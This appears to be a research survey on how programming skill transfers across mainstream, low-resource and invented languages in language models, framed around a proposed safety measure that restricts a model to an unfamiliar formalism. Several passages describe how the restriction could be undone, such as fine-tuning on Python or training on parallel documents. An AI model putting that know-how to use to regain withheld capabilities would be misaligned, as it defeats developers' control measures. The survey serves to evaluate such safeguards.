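# How Coding Skill Transfers Between Obscure, Invented and Mainstream Programming Languages in AI Models

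## What it means for coding skill to transfer, and what the restriction would be

Large language models learn to program by training on text that includes a lot of source code, most of it in a few mainstream languages such as Python, Java and C. They can also write programs in languages that are much rarer in their training data, and some of that skill may come from the mainstream ones. Transfer is the effect of training in one programming language on performance, or speed of learning, in another. The language a model trains in is called the source language, and the one it is later tested in is called the target language.

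Transfer has a commercial use, since some companies have in-house languages that no public model knows. It also matters for an idea in AI safety, called the restriction here, in which a developer would let a model see code only in an unfamiliar formalism. The developer would hope that the model could do useful work in the formalism but could not readily work with ordinary software, and so would be much less able to do things like break into a server. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on how much skill carries over from the formalism to mainstream languages such as Python and C.

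How familiar a model is with a language depends mostly on how much public code exists in it. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counted repositories (project folders) on GitHub in July 2025 and found 21.5 million for Python, 18.7 million for Java and 22,200 for Racket, a low-resource language. MoonBit, whose compiler came out in December 2024, had 400, and the paper classes it as a no-resource language because models had seen virtually none of it. Esoteric languages such as Brainfuck, which are made as puzzles or jokes, are further from the mainstream. So are invented formalisms, which someone makes up for an experiment or a restriction and which do not appear in public text.

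### What there is to know in a language

Some kinds of programming knowledge carry over to a new language better than others. In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) divided a human programmer's knowledge into what they called syntactic and semantic knowledge. Syntactic knowledge covers arbitrary details, such as the format of a loop or the name of a library function. Semantic knowledge is independent of any one language, and includes what an array is and how to sort a list. According to Shneiderman and Mayer, a second language is fairly easy to learn if it keeps the concepts of the first and changes only the notation, but one with radically different concepts may be as hard to learn as a first language, or harder.

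For models it helps to cut more finely, into four layers. A small task shows where the cuts fall: count the vowels in a string, that is, in a piece of text. In Python:

```python
def count_vowels(s):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        if c in "aeiou":
            n = n + 1
    return n
```

In a made-up notation:

```
count_vowels s {
    0 -> n
    s >> c {
        c ? "aeiou" { n - 1 -> n }
    }
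    n !
}
```

In the notation, `->` stores the value on its left under the name on its right, `>>` takes the characters of a string one at a time, `?` tests whether a character is in a string, `-` adds, and `!` returns the result.

Syntax is the set of rules for what counts as a well-formed program. Python requires a colon at the end of the `for` line and indentation for whatever belongs to the loop, where the notation uses braces. A program with a syntax error usually does not run, so this layer is fairly easy to score by itself. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores programs in Cangjie, a language first released in 2024, by the share that compile (meaning that the language's translator program accepts them) and the share that pass every hidden test. Cangjie has strict rules about data types, so the compile score also picks up type errors, such as confusing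 a number with a string.

The next layer is meaning, or what each construct does when the program runs. (Computer scientists call this semantics, but Shneiderman and Mayer used that word differently.) In the made-up notation, the minus sign is easy to misread. Someone who parses the program correctly but reads `n - 1` as in Python will wrongly predict −3 for "banana", which has three vowels. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models for this kind of mistake. The test gives a model the written rules of a small C-like language and asks what a program does under those rules. In one variant, plus and minus swap meanings, so the rules conflict with the usual meanings of the symbols. In another, symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian-Albanian script take on the usual meanings, so the model has no familiar symbols to rely on.

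Real languages have such traps too. Python numbers the rows of a table from 0 and R, a language for statistics, numbers them from 1, so the first five rows are `0:5` in Python and `1:5` in R. Asking R for item zero gives a useless result with no error message. *It's Like Python But* (Shrestha, Barik and Parnin, 2018), a study of human programmers moving from Python to R, uses the term positive transfer when earlier learning helps and negative transfer when it gets in the way. Names can also mislead. Giagnorio and colleagues found when translating test problems that Python's List corresponds to MoonBit's Array.

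Coding skill also includes knowing a language's libraries and tools. An experienced Python programmer might solve the vowel task in one line, `sum(s.count(v) for v in "aeiou")`, because Python comes with a function that counts occurrences. A newcomer to the made-up notation can't tell from its grammar whether it has a similar function, or what that function is called. This knowledge is mostly factual and goes out of date. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists invented, deprecated and incompatible library calls as common failures. Programs also rely on libraries for much of their interaction with the outside world, such as fetching a web page.

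The rest of the skill doesn't depend on the language. The plan for counting vowels is the same in both programs: start at zero, go through the characters, and add one for each vowel. Tracking the program's state is also the same. On "banana", the value of `n` after each letter is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 in both programs. Debugging doesn't depend on the language either. Both programs return 1 for "Apple" because the list of vowels has no capitals, so someone who finds the fault in one program also knows what is wrong with the other.

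*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) measures this layer separately by asking a model to solve programming-contest problems under three conditions: with no help, after writing its own explanation of the algorithm, and with an expert's explanation in the prompt. If the model fails even with the expert's explanation, its difficulty is in turning a correct plan into code. There is also some evidence that this division exists inside models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that in the two models it examines, the early stages of processing carry mostly syntax, the middle stages carry the algorithm's logic in a form largely independent of the language, and the late stages rebuild the syntax for output.

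### How a model gains a language

*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages usually used to train a model for code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of prose and code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training process uses the scores to adjust the model. For code, the scorer is usually a program that runs each attempt against tests. Ordinary code can enter at any of these stages, so the restriction would have to apply to all of them.

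A trained model can come to use a target language in three ways. The first is zero-shot, with no examples and no extra training. When Wu and colleagues run RL in one language and test zero-shot in Go, PHP or Ruby, they mean that the model had no training on the task in those languages, though its pretraining data may well have included plenty of Go. A zero-shot test of a restricted model in Python would be much harder, because the model would not have trained on Python at any stage.

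The model may also learn in context, from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). This material can be a few worked examples or passages that a search tool finds in the manual. Shen and colleagues also let the model browse the documentation, run small pieces of code to see what happens, and revise, for up to 15 turns per problem. For esoteric languages such as Brainfuck, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes metaprogramming, in which the model writes a program in a familiar language that outputs the Brainfuck program.

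The remaining way is further training, either fine-tuning on chosen tasks or more pretraining on raw code in the target language. Giagnorio and colleagues use both, with the recent code they could collect from 2,159 repositories in Gleam, another no-resource language, and 262 in MoonBit. The interesting measure here is how much data and computing it takes to bring the model up to a given standard.

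### Able at once, or quicker to learn

"Transfer" covers two effects, and one can occur without the other. *Jumpstart* is the gain on the target task before any training on it. *Time to threshold* measures how much sooner the learner reaches a fixed standard once it starts training on the target. Both terms come from RL research, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines them.

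Suppose a model that has never seen code needs a billion words of Python to solve half the problems on a test. A second model, already trained on an invented formalism, also solves none of them at first but reaches half after a hundred million words of Python. The earlier training gives no jumpstart, but it makes learning ten times faster. A test given only before the Python training would show no transfer.

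*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures the saving from pretraining in units of data. Suppose a model pretrained on something else is fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python and reaches a certain validation loss, the average error in predicting Python text it has not seen. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need D_F + D_T characters of Python to reach the same loss. D_T is the effective data transferred, and D_F + D_T is the total effective data. In the paper's labelled example, a small model pretrained on ordinary text is fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and D_T is some 300 million characters, about a thousand times D_F.

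One question in the curriculum survey is whether the time a learner spent on the source task should count toward the training time for transfer. A company deciding how to train a model should count it. But someone who obtains a restricted model and wants to teach it Python needs to count only the time spent on Python, because the developer has already done the source training.

### Scoring programs: pass@1 and pass@100

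The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. If each attempt at a problem passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example problems, each with the probability that its model passes on a single attempt.

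| Problem | One attempt | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 0.999 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | over 0.999 |
| Decode a string whose letters rotate in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.80 |

So on these three problems the same model scores 36% at pass@1 and 80% at pass@100. In practice nobody knows p, so Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random batch of k attempts contains at least one that passes. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one attempt in 200 passes, a random batch of 100 has an even chance of containing it, so the pass@100 estimate for that problem is 0.5.

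How capable a model appears in an unfamiliar language can depend entirely on which of the two scores is used. If it had a one in a hundred chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 would be 1% and its pass@100 about 63%. It would look hopeless to a user who wants one answer, but it would be quite useful to a user who can automatically check whether a program works. Without such a check, pass@100 overstates what the user gets, because someone still has to find a working program among the hundred attempts.

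### Three versions of the restriction

Any version of the restriction could be tested the way researchers test data filtering, which removes chosen material from training data so that a model never learns it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withhold medical text, then test the model on medical questions and on subjects they meant to keep. They also measure the compute slowdown, which is a hundredfold if the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. Finally, they test how well the filtering holds up when someone fine-tunes the model to restore the skill. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures this resistance as the amount of fine-tuning compute needed for full recovery.

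Applied to code, the test needs two comparison models of the same size, one trained on ordinary code and one trained on no code at all. A restricted model should be good at programming in its own formalism, since otherwise the developer could simply leave code out of the training data. In mainstream languages, it should perform about as well as the no-code model on both pass@1 and pass@100, even when given a manual and an interpreter (the program that runs code). Teaching it Python should also take nearly as much training as teaching the no-code model. If it takes less, the difference is transfer in the second sense, faster learning.

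The mildest version uses an obscure real language, say Racket, and removes all other code from training. It works if the model programs well in Racket and meets these conditions in Python, C and other languages. But Racket programs run on ordinary computers and can open files and network connections, so a test of this version has to include harmful tasks done in Racket itself.

Another version replaces Racket with an invented language that can express anything Python can, including network access, but for which outsiders have no manual or interpreter. Because the language includes every dangerous operation Python has, safety would depend on the model being unable to transfer its skill to other languages and on outsiders having no program to translate its output into Python. It would be strong evidence against transfer if the model wrote large, working programs in the invented language but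 still needed about as much Python training as a model that has never seen code.

The strictest version is an invented language that cannot express certain operations at all. The small language of Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrates this, though they built it for another purpose. It has assignment, arithmetic, comparisons, branches and loops. Its programs can calculate indefinitely, but no statement sends data anywhere. One can check that no program in the language can reach a network by reading the definition and inspecting the interpreter. The claim that a model trained on the language cannot write network code in Python is about transfer and needs separate evidence. Researchers could test it by teaching Python to this model and to one whose invented language includes network operations. If the omission matters, the first model should lag on network tasks by more than it lags on other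 tasks.

### Which way the skill travels

How well skill in Python carries over to an obscure language is only weak evidence of how well skill in that language carries over to Python. Hernandez and colleagues describe the closeness of two kinds of data as depending on direction. In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023) find that the best languages to train on, Kotlin and JavaScript, differ from the best to test on, Java and Go.

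The vowel task suggests why. A model that knows Python has to learn only five symbols to use the made-up notation, though one of them is misleading. A model that knows only the notation has about as many symbols to learn in Python, but it also has to learn the libraries, tools and habits of millions of projects, which it can't have learned from the notation. However, because of those projects, Python manuals, examples and training data are easy to find, while a no-resource language has hardly any.

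Most transfer experiments go from mainstream languages to obscure ones, because that is where the practical demand is. The restriction, however, depends on transfer from obscure languages to mainstream ones. If a model trained on Python fails in MoonBit, we learn little about how a model trained on MoonBit would do in Python.

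## Training on one mainstream language and testing on another

Some models now write a dozen mainstream languages about equally well. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models the same programming-contest problems in twelve languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 71% of them in Python and between 66% and 72% in nine of the other eleven languages. Other models were less consistent, such as a Qwen3 model that solved 74% in Python but only 48% in Rust. These results are weak evidence about transfer, because such models have usually trained on code in all of the languages. Measuring transfer requires controlling what goes into the training data.

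Most of the controlled experiments in this section train a model on one mainstream language and test it on another. The results most relevant to the restriction are those from tests on Python.

### Models trained on a single language

The most direct method is to train a model from scratch on one language and test it in another. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues did this for Python, Java and JavaScript (a different language from Java) in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2023). They trained each single-language model on 210 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and another model on 210 billion tokens of each of the three languages. They tested the models on nearly a thousand short, basic problems, which a program had converted from Python into the other languages. Each prompt described the task and included the first line of the function in the target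 language, so the model had a strong hint about which language to write.

These scores are for the largest models, which have 13 billion parameters (weights). The first number is pass@1 and the number in brackets is pass@100.

| Trained on | Tested in Python | Tested in Java | Tested in JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 32.0% (77.2%) | 5.7% (32.8%) | 13.8% (58.6%) |
| Java only | 0.1% (5.7%) | 19.6% (61.5%) | 10.4% (50.4%) |
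| JavaScript only | 2.8% (25.3%) | 8.7% (38.7%) | 23.6% (61.1%) |
| All three | 34.5% (80.0%) | 30.1% (70.5%) | 35.3% (78.3%) |

Models trained on only one language could still solve some problems in another when given many attempts. On pass@100, which allows a hundred attempts per problem, the JavaScript-only model solved a quarter of the Python problems, and the Python-only model did nearly as well in JavaScript as the model trained on JavaScript. The restriction looks more promising on pass@1, where the Java-only model programmed moderately well in Java but almost never wrote a working Python function.

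Transfer into Python also grew quickly with model size. The JavaScript-only models had a pass@100 in Python of about 1% at 125 million and 672 million parameters, 5% at 2.7 billion and 25% at 13 billion. The Java-only models went from 0% to 6% over the same range. Current frontier models are much larger than any of these, so a large model trained only on Java might do better in Python than these did.

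Adding solved examples to the prompt also helped. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues included three solved Python problems, the largest Java-only model's pass@1 in Python rose from 0.1% to 3.2%. About 0.3 points of that increase was automatic, since the three problems were also in the test. Across the models, the examples mainly reduced syntax and compile errors in languages the model had not trained on, and did much less to help models solve hard problems.

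The "single-language" models, however, had not really trained on a single language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues sorted files by extension and checked that each file was valid in its language. But a valid Python file can contain JavaScript inside a string, as often happens in web projects, and comments can be about any language. One of their examples is a Python script that writes a JavaScript file. They call this mixing "data spillover" and think it explains most of the transfer they found. On their account, the Java-only model fails in Python because Java files contain very little Python, and every model manages some JavaScript because JavaScript is common in files of other languages.

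This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred the amount of stray code from the test scores it is supposed to explain, instead of counting it. They also allow that some of the transfer may be real generalisation, and they suggest testing this with a newly designed language that appears in nobody's training data. They point out that even this language would probably have loops, lists and conditions much like those of existing languages.

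If stray Python code in the training data raised the scores, real transfer from Java to Python would be even smaller than they suggest, which gives the restriction some support. But the restriction would also be hard to apply, because small amounts of accidental code would be enough to teach a model a language. A developer who wanted to keep Python out would have to search strings, comments and documentation as well as `.py` files. A useful model also has to be trained on a lot of English, and much of the online English about computers contains code.

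The experiment also measured only how well the models handled a new language without further training. Nobody then trained the Java-only model on Python to see whether it learned faster than a model never trained on code. The same paper does offer a hint about the opposite direction, how further training on Python affects other languages. It tests CodeGen, a public model released both before and after a final stage of training on Python alone. At 16 billion parameters, the extra Python training raised pass@1 from 26% to 33% in JavaScript and from 10% to 19% in PHP, while Java fell from 28% to 27%.

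Reading an unfamiliar language seems to be easier for models than writing it. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict what a short function in one of 19 languages would return for a given input. Two of the models, phi-1 and phi-1.5, had trained only on English and Python. They predicted the output correctly 16% to 26% of the time in the other languages, against about 26% in Python. So a model that has learned only Python can follow a simple program in most other languages about as well as in Python, though it does poorly in both cases. Some of the correct answers may be guesses based on the input and the names in the code. When asked to work backwards from the output to the input, phi-1 scored 12% in Python and 24% in Perl, which is hard to explain if the score measures knowledge of the language.

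### A second language or a second reading

The largest study of how languages affect one another in pretraining is by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*. It measures validation loss and begins with a standard formula for how that loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants N_c and D_c scale the two terms, and the exponents α_N and α_D set how fast they shrink. For example, if α_D were 0.3, doubling the data would cut the second term by 19%. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and it is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what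 a programmer will write next.

Yang and colleagues trained 420 models from scratch to fit the formula separately for each language. The models covered seven languages (Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust), ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained the most from more data and larger models. It also had the highest L_∞, while C# had the lowest, followed by Java and Rust. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the strict rules and uniform conventions of C# and the wide variety of styles in Python.

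Sixty of these models were trained on Rust alone and another sixty on Go alone. The published analysis covers only how well each model predicts the language it was trained on. Testing the models in Python would have measured transfer directly.

The next experiment tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of Java, for example, should train on the same Java again or on some C#. Yang and colleagues trained 28 models on 128 billion tokens each. Seven were baselines, one per language, which went through the same 64 billion tokens twice. The other 21 covered every pair of languages, and each went through the 64 billion tokens for both of its languages once.

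The published formula for the gain has its sign reversed. It gives a negative number when the loss improves, but positive numbers are improvements in the text. The main table also has losses in the wrong cells, and lists Java's baseline as 0.794 instead of the 0.903 given in the text. The table's percentages fit the text, so this section uses them. A positive percentage means that the partner language lowered the loss more than a second reading did.

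| Language | Change in its own result with Python as partner | Change in Python's result with it as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Java | +6.0% | +1.4% |
| JavaScript | +5.5% | −1.1% |
| Go | +4.8% | −2.1% |
| TypeScript | +4.2% | −1.0% |
| Rust | +3.9% | −2.7% |
| C# | +3.8% | −1.7% |

For six of the seven languages, adding code from any of the other languages to the training data worked better than repeating code in the same language. The exception was Python, where adding Java was slightly better than repeating Python code and adding any other language was slightly worse. Adding Python helped all the other languages, and it was the best addition for JavaScript, TypeScript, Go and C#.

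The negative numbers mean that training on 64 billion tokens of Rust was slightly less useful for a model's Python than rereading 64 billion tokens of Python, so they do not show that Rust damages a model's Python. There was only one model per mixture, so differences of 1% or 2% may be partly noise, though five of the six are in the same direction, which is probably not chance.

The table from Athiwaratkun and colleagues has the same pattern. Training on the other two languages as well raised pass@1 by 10.5 points in Java and 11.7 points in JavaScript, but by only 2.5 points in Python. This comparison favors the added languages more, because the three-language model trained for three times as long in total, yet Python still gained little. The three-language model also had a higher loss in each language than the corresponding single-language model, but at 13 billion parameters it solved more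 problems in all of them. Loss can therefore be a misleading measure, since a small rise in Python loss could accompany better Python programs.

This asymmetry matters because the restriction needs transfer into Python to be weak. If training on other languages does little to improve a model's Python, then a model trained on some strange formalism might have to learn Python nearly from the beginning. Weak transfer into Python is also useful because there is plenty of public Python code to train on, which makes it a natural choice for anyone trying to undo a restriction.

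However, the experiment can't show this, because every model in it trained on 64 billion tokens of the target language. A model trained on that much Python has already learned most of what another language could have taught it, such as how loops work or how to plan a sorting routine. Suppose that reading Rust helps a model as much as reading one billion tokens of Python. This would add less than 2% to the effective data of a model that already has 64 billion tokens, and reading the Python a second time could easily help more. But it would be a big head start for a restricted model, which has never seen Python. The small effect in Yang's table therefore puts almost no limit on how much a restricted model would already know.

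To answer that question, someone would have to repeat the earlier comparison with a no-code model, replacing the restricted model with one trained only on Rust. Even this would only test transfer from a mainstream language. Yang and colleagues note that their seven languages don't include any with little public code.

They also tested whether it helps to show a model the same program in two languages, one directly after the other. Their corpus had 900 billion tokens of code, in which Python programs had equivalents in the other six languages. One version of the training data placed each program next to its translation, and the other shuffled all the programs. At 7 billion parameters, pairing raised pass@1 in Java from 15% to 32% but lowered it in Python from 34% to 26%, and the average over five languages barely changed. Pairing also improved translation between languages that never appeared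 together, such as Java and Go, perhaps because the model had learned to connect both to Python. Translation into Python scored well below the other directions. Parallel programs can also help in fine-tuning.

This suggests that the amount of transfer, and so how well the restriction works, depends partly on whether the training data connects the languages. A developer could exclude any document that shows the invented formalism beside Python. But an outsider who obtained the formalism's manual could write such documents and train the model on them.

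### Similar languages

Yang and colleagues conclude that languages with similar syntax help each other most, but their results only partly support this. Their best example is Java and C#, which have similar syntax. Java's loss fell by 20.6% with C# as its partner, but C#'s loss fell by only 1.9% with Java, among the smallest gains C# had from any partner. Python also lowered JavaScript's loss more than TypeScript did (5.5% against 4.7%), even though TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations added.

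Java's large gains may reflect a problem with its baseline run. Java was one of the most predictable languages in the single-language runs, yet its baseline in the mixing experiment had the highest loss of all seven, at 0.903. If something went wrong in that run, pairing Java with any other language would appear to help. Without Java, the table offers only weak evidence that similarity between languages matters.

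Other studies give better evidence that skill transfers more easily between similar languages. *Droid* (2025) tests detectors that judge whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of code. Detectors trained on C and C++ worked reasonably well on C# and Java, which share much of their syntax. Python and JavaScript were hard for every detector that had not trained on them. Baltaji and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on Ruby did almost as well in Crystal, which borrows its syntax from Ruby, and that fine-tuning on Lisp worked very well for Scheme, a dialect of Lisp.

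Syntax is only part of what makes training data varied, and perhaps not the main part. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) kept the total number of training examples fixed and spread them over one, two, four or six languages. Results in languages outside the training set did not clearly improve as languages were added. The paper explains that a greater variety of problems helps more than seeing similar problems in more languages. The models started from a component already trained on many languages, which may have hidden some of the benefit of adding more. But if the explanation is right, it counts slightly against the restriction, since a model could learn most of the transferable skill from a single language with enough different problems in it.

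### Fine-tuning on a task in one language

Baltaji and colleagues covered far more languages than anyone above, with up to 41 targets for a single task, but they studied a later stage of training. They started from CodeT5, a small model (220 million parameters) whose pretraining had already included Python, Java, JavaScript and five other languages. They then fine-tuned copies of it on a task in one language and tested each copy on the same task in the others. This made 58 fine-tuned models and 1,808 tests, on four tasks:

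| Task | Fine-tuned in the target language | Fine-tuned in another language | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two programs solve the same problem | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repair a broken program | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Decide whether a program will compile or load | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Name the kind of algorithm a program needs | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning a model on another language achieves most of the score that fine-tuning on the target language would. But much of what the model learned was probably how to do the task, rather than anything about programming. CodeT5 had never had to produce algorithm names when it scored 0.01 on naming algorithms, so the score doesn't show that it understood nothing about them. Examples in any language would teach it to produce those labels.

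One of the 20 source languages that Baltaji and colleagues compared on low-resource targets was Brainfuck, an esoteric language with eight one-character commands. It was the worst source for deciding whether two programs solve the same problem, with an average of 0.55, hardly better than no fine-tuning. For repairing programs it came fourth, at 0.77, ahead of Java and C++. It was the best source for repairing Clojure and Bash, but it probably doesn't teach a model more than Java does about fixing programs in those languages. The researchers made the broken programs by inserting, deleting and replacing small pieces of working ones, and they scored repairs by how closely the text matched the original, without running the code. A model can do well on that measure by copying the input and changing very little, which it could learn as easily from Brainfuck as from any other language.

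Here the source language is esoteric and the target languages are ordinary, which is the direction the restriction concerns. But we can learn little about the restriction from this result, because CodeT5 had learned eight ordinary languages before it saw the Brainfuck examples.

Kotlin was the best source language overall, although it was not in CodeT5's pretraining data. Of the six source languages common to all four tasks, C++ came last and Python tied with C for fourth, a weaker result for Python than in the pretraining experiments. Python was again the hardest target, this time among ten common targets and with a different model and different tasks. Most of the gaps between targets were small, but in naming algorithms Python scored 0.37 and Rust 0.53.

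An older study, *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2022), found Python to be a very good language to train on, at least when the test language was Ruby. Each model was pretrained on one language and fine-tuned on one language, neither of them Ruby. Fine-tuning on Python gave the best results in searching for Ruby code. The pretraining language made little difference, with scores of 0.37 for JavaScript and 0.36 for both Python and Go.

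To find out what makes a good source language, Baltaji and colleagues trained a separate model to rank the sources for each target. It used information about each pair of languages, including how they handle types and memory, how many keywords and names they share, and whether CodeT5 had trained on them. Shared keywords and names were the most useful for the ranking on average over the four tasks, and whether the languages had been in the pretraining data mattered less. Historical descent, such as C++ growing out of C, was not enough by itself to predict the best sources.

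This result is some reason to expect less transfer from a formalism designed to share no keywords or names with Python. But the ranking compares real languages, which all overlap somewhat, and it predicts which source language is best for a model that already knows how to program. It does not measure how much transfer would remain with no overlap.

Transfer can also fail when a task depends on habits that differ between languages. In *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios*, Kusama, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained models to add log statements, the lines that record what a program is doing. Training on one language at a time worked better overall than training on a mixture of five. Programmers place and word log statements differently in each language, so examples from JavaScript can be a poor guide to logging in Python.

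For the fifth task, writing new code, Baltaji and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Instead, they used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and put three solved problems in the source language into the prompt before asking for a function in the target language. The paper's general conclusion that transfer beats zero-shot use is based on the four fine-tuned tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that in the code-writing task, examples from another language often made the model perform worse than no examples at all. Different features also predicted a good source language for this task, namely how the languages write down types and how many literal numbers and strings their programs share.

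One likely reason for the failure is that Llama could already program in the target languages, so examples in another language added little and could mislead it. Athiwaratkun and colleagues saw their own models misled in this way. When they put a Python solution in the prompt and asked for the same function in Ruby, the model sometimes wrote Python.

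## Reinforcement learning in one language and testing in others

Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (RL) in Python mostly didn't improve a small model's Ruby, even though RL rewards a model for solving a problem and the problem is the same in every language.

Their experiments test transfer between languages the model had already seen in pretraining, and the test languages are less popular than most of those used for reinforcement learning. The experiment at the end of this section tests transfer from low-resource languages to Python, which is closer to the kind of transfer the restriction depends on.

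### Practice in one language at a time

The usual RL method for code, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, draw 32 attempts per problem and give each one an "advantage":

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

The reward R_i is 1 if attempt i passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in 32 passes, its advantage is about 5.6 and that of each failure is about −0.2. If all 32 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so RL depends on the model already succeeding sometimes.

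Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on 6,617 problems from the contest site Codeforces and tested it on 377. The problems are in English and the tests check only a program's output, so "training in Python" means only that the prompt asks for Python and the checker runs Python. They used eleven languages for training and tested in three of them: Go, PHP and Ruby.

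RL in the target language steadily improved the model over 1,000 training steps. RL in a different language, averaged over the ten other sources, helped little and sometimes made the model worse. All scores were low, between about 1% and 9% at pass@1, so even the best runs solved only about 30 of the 377 problems on a typical attempt. The average may hide differences between sources. For example, training on Python could help Ruby a little while training on Bash hurts it.

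Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained on preferences between answers, which might have interfered with transfer. To check, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on code in the source language only, then ran RL in that language. Transfer was again weak. Baltaji and colleagues also found weak transfer when they put examples from another language in the prompt.

### The same problems in eight languages

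Wu and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning before RL determines how well the benefits of RL transfer to other languages. They proposed Parallel-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), which trains the model on programs that solve the same problem in several languages.

The researchers took 3,111 problems from two public collections, leaving out any from Codeforces. Most of the solutions were in Python, so they had a much larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, translate them into the other languages, and kept only the translations that passed the tests, about 57%. They then replaced the original code in a general fine-tuning dataset with 142,000 of the resulting programs, in one of four ways. The per-language and per-problem figures below are calculated from their totals.

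| Fine-tuning code | Problems seen in each language | Programs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Source language only | 3,111 | about 46, all in the source |
| Eight languages, parallel | 3,111 | about 6 in each language |
| Eight languages, not parallel | about 390 | about 46, all in one language |
| Target language only | 3,111 | about 46, all in the target |

The parallel programs were written in eight languages (Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua), which did not include Go, PHP or Ruby. After fine-tuning, the researchers ran RL in C++ or Python for every model except the target-only one. They ran that model's RL in the target language, as a comparison to show what training can achieve when no transfer is needed.

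Parallel programs gave the best transfer to Go, PHP and Ruby. When the source was C++, fine-tuning on unpaired programs in eight languages also beat fine-tuning on C++ alone, but by a smaller margin. When the source was Python and the targets were the other seven languages in the mixture, the model fine-tuned on parallel programs beat the models trained only in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more effectively in a language it has seen often, then apply the improvement to other languages.

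The absolute gains are small. Wu and colleagues plot pass@1 scores on a scale from 0% to 8%, even for the comparison model trained in the target language, so no mixture can have gained more than a few points over another. The exact scores they give are for RL and testing in Python, where the parallel model reached 12.36% after 500 steps and the non-parallel model 12.47%.

Those two numbers show that the parallel model was no better at Python after RL than the non-parallel one. This helps address a weakness in the design, since the parallel mixture includes all 3,111 problems in Python and the non-parallel one only about 390, which could have made the parallel model better at Python. The pairing seems to have affected how widely the improvement spread but not how large it was in Python.

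The same pattern appeared in a second task, judging whether a program solves a problem. Scores reached about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer would be useful here because the training examples are programs that people submitted, and some languages have few submissions. Wu and colleagues had 75,194 Java submissions to test on but only 1,150 in Ruby.

The improvement extended to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were not in the parallel data. This is worrying for the restriction, but Llama's pretraining data had included all three languages. Training on parallel programs may have made it easier for Llama to use what it had learned about them in pretraining, and a model that had never been trained on those languages would have no such learning to use.

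### Why code might transfer worse than prose

A model trained on a task in English can often do the same task in German or French without training on it in those languages. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why this transfer works less well for code.

One difference between ordinary text and code is that text contains many translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster found that 0.34% of the training data for Google's PaLM model contained a sentence and its translation, more than 30 million pairs in all. Code files are nearly always in one language and rarely include a second version of the program in another.

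The other reason is that people write about the same things in every human language, but use programming languages for different jobs. Someone who trains a language model will probably write the script in Python and is unlikely to write it in Ruby. Programming languages also differ more in vocabulary than human languages do. Most English words have a German equivalent, but a programming language without classes has no keyword for defining one, and Java makes the programmer declare that a variable is true-or-false, while Python doesn't.

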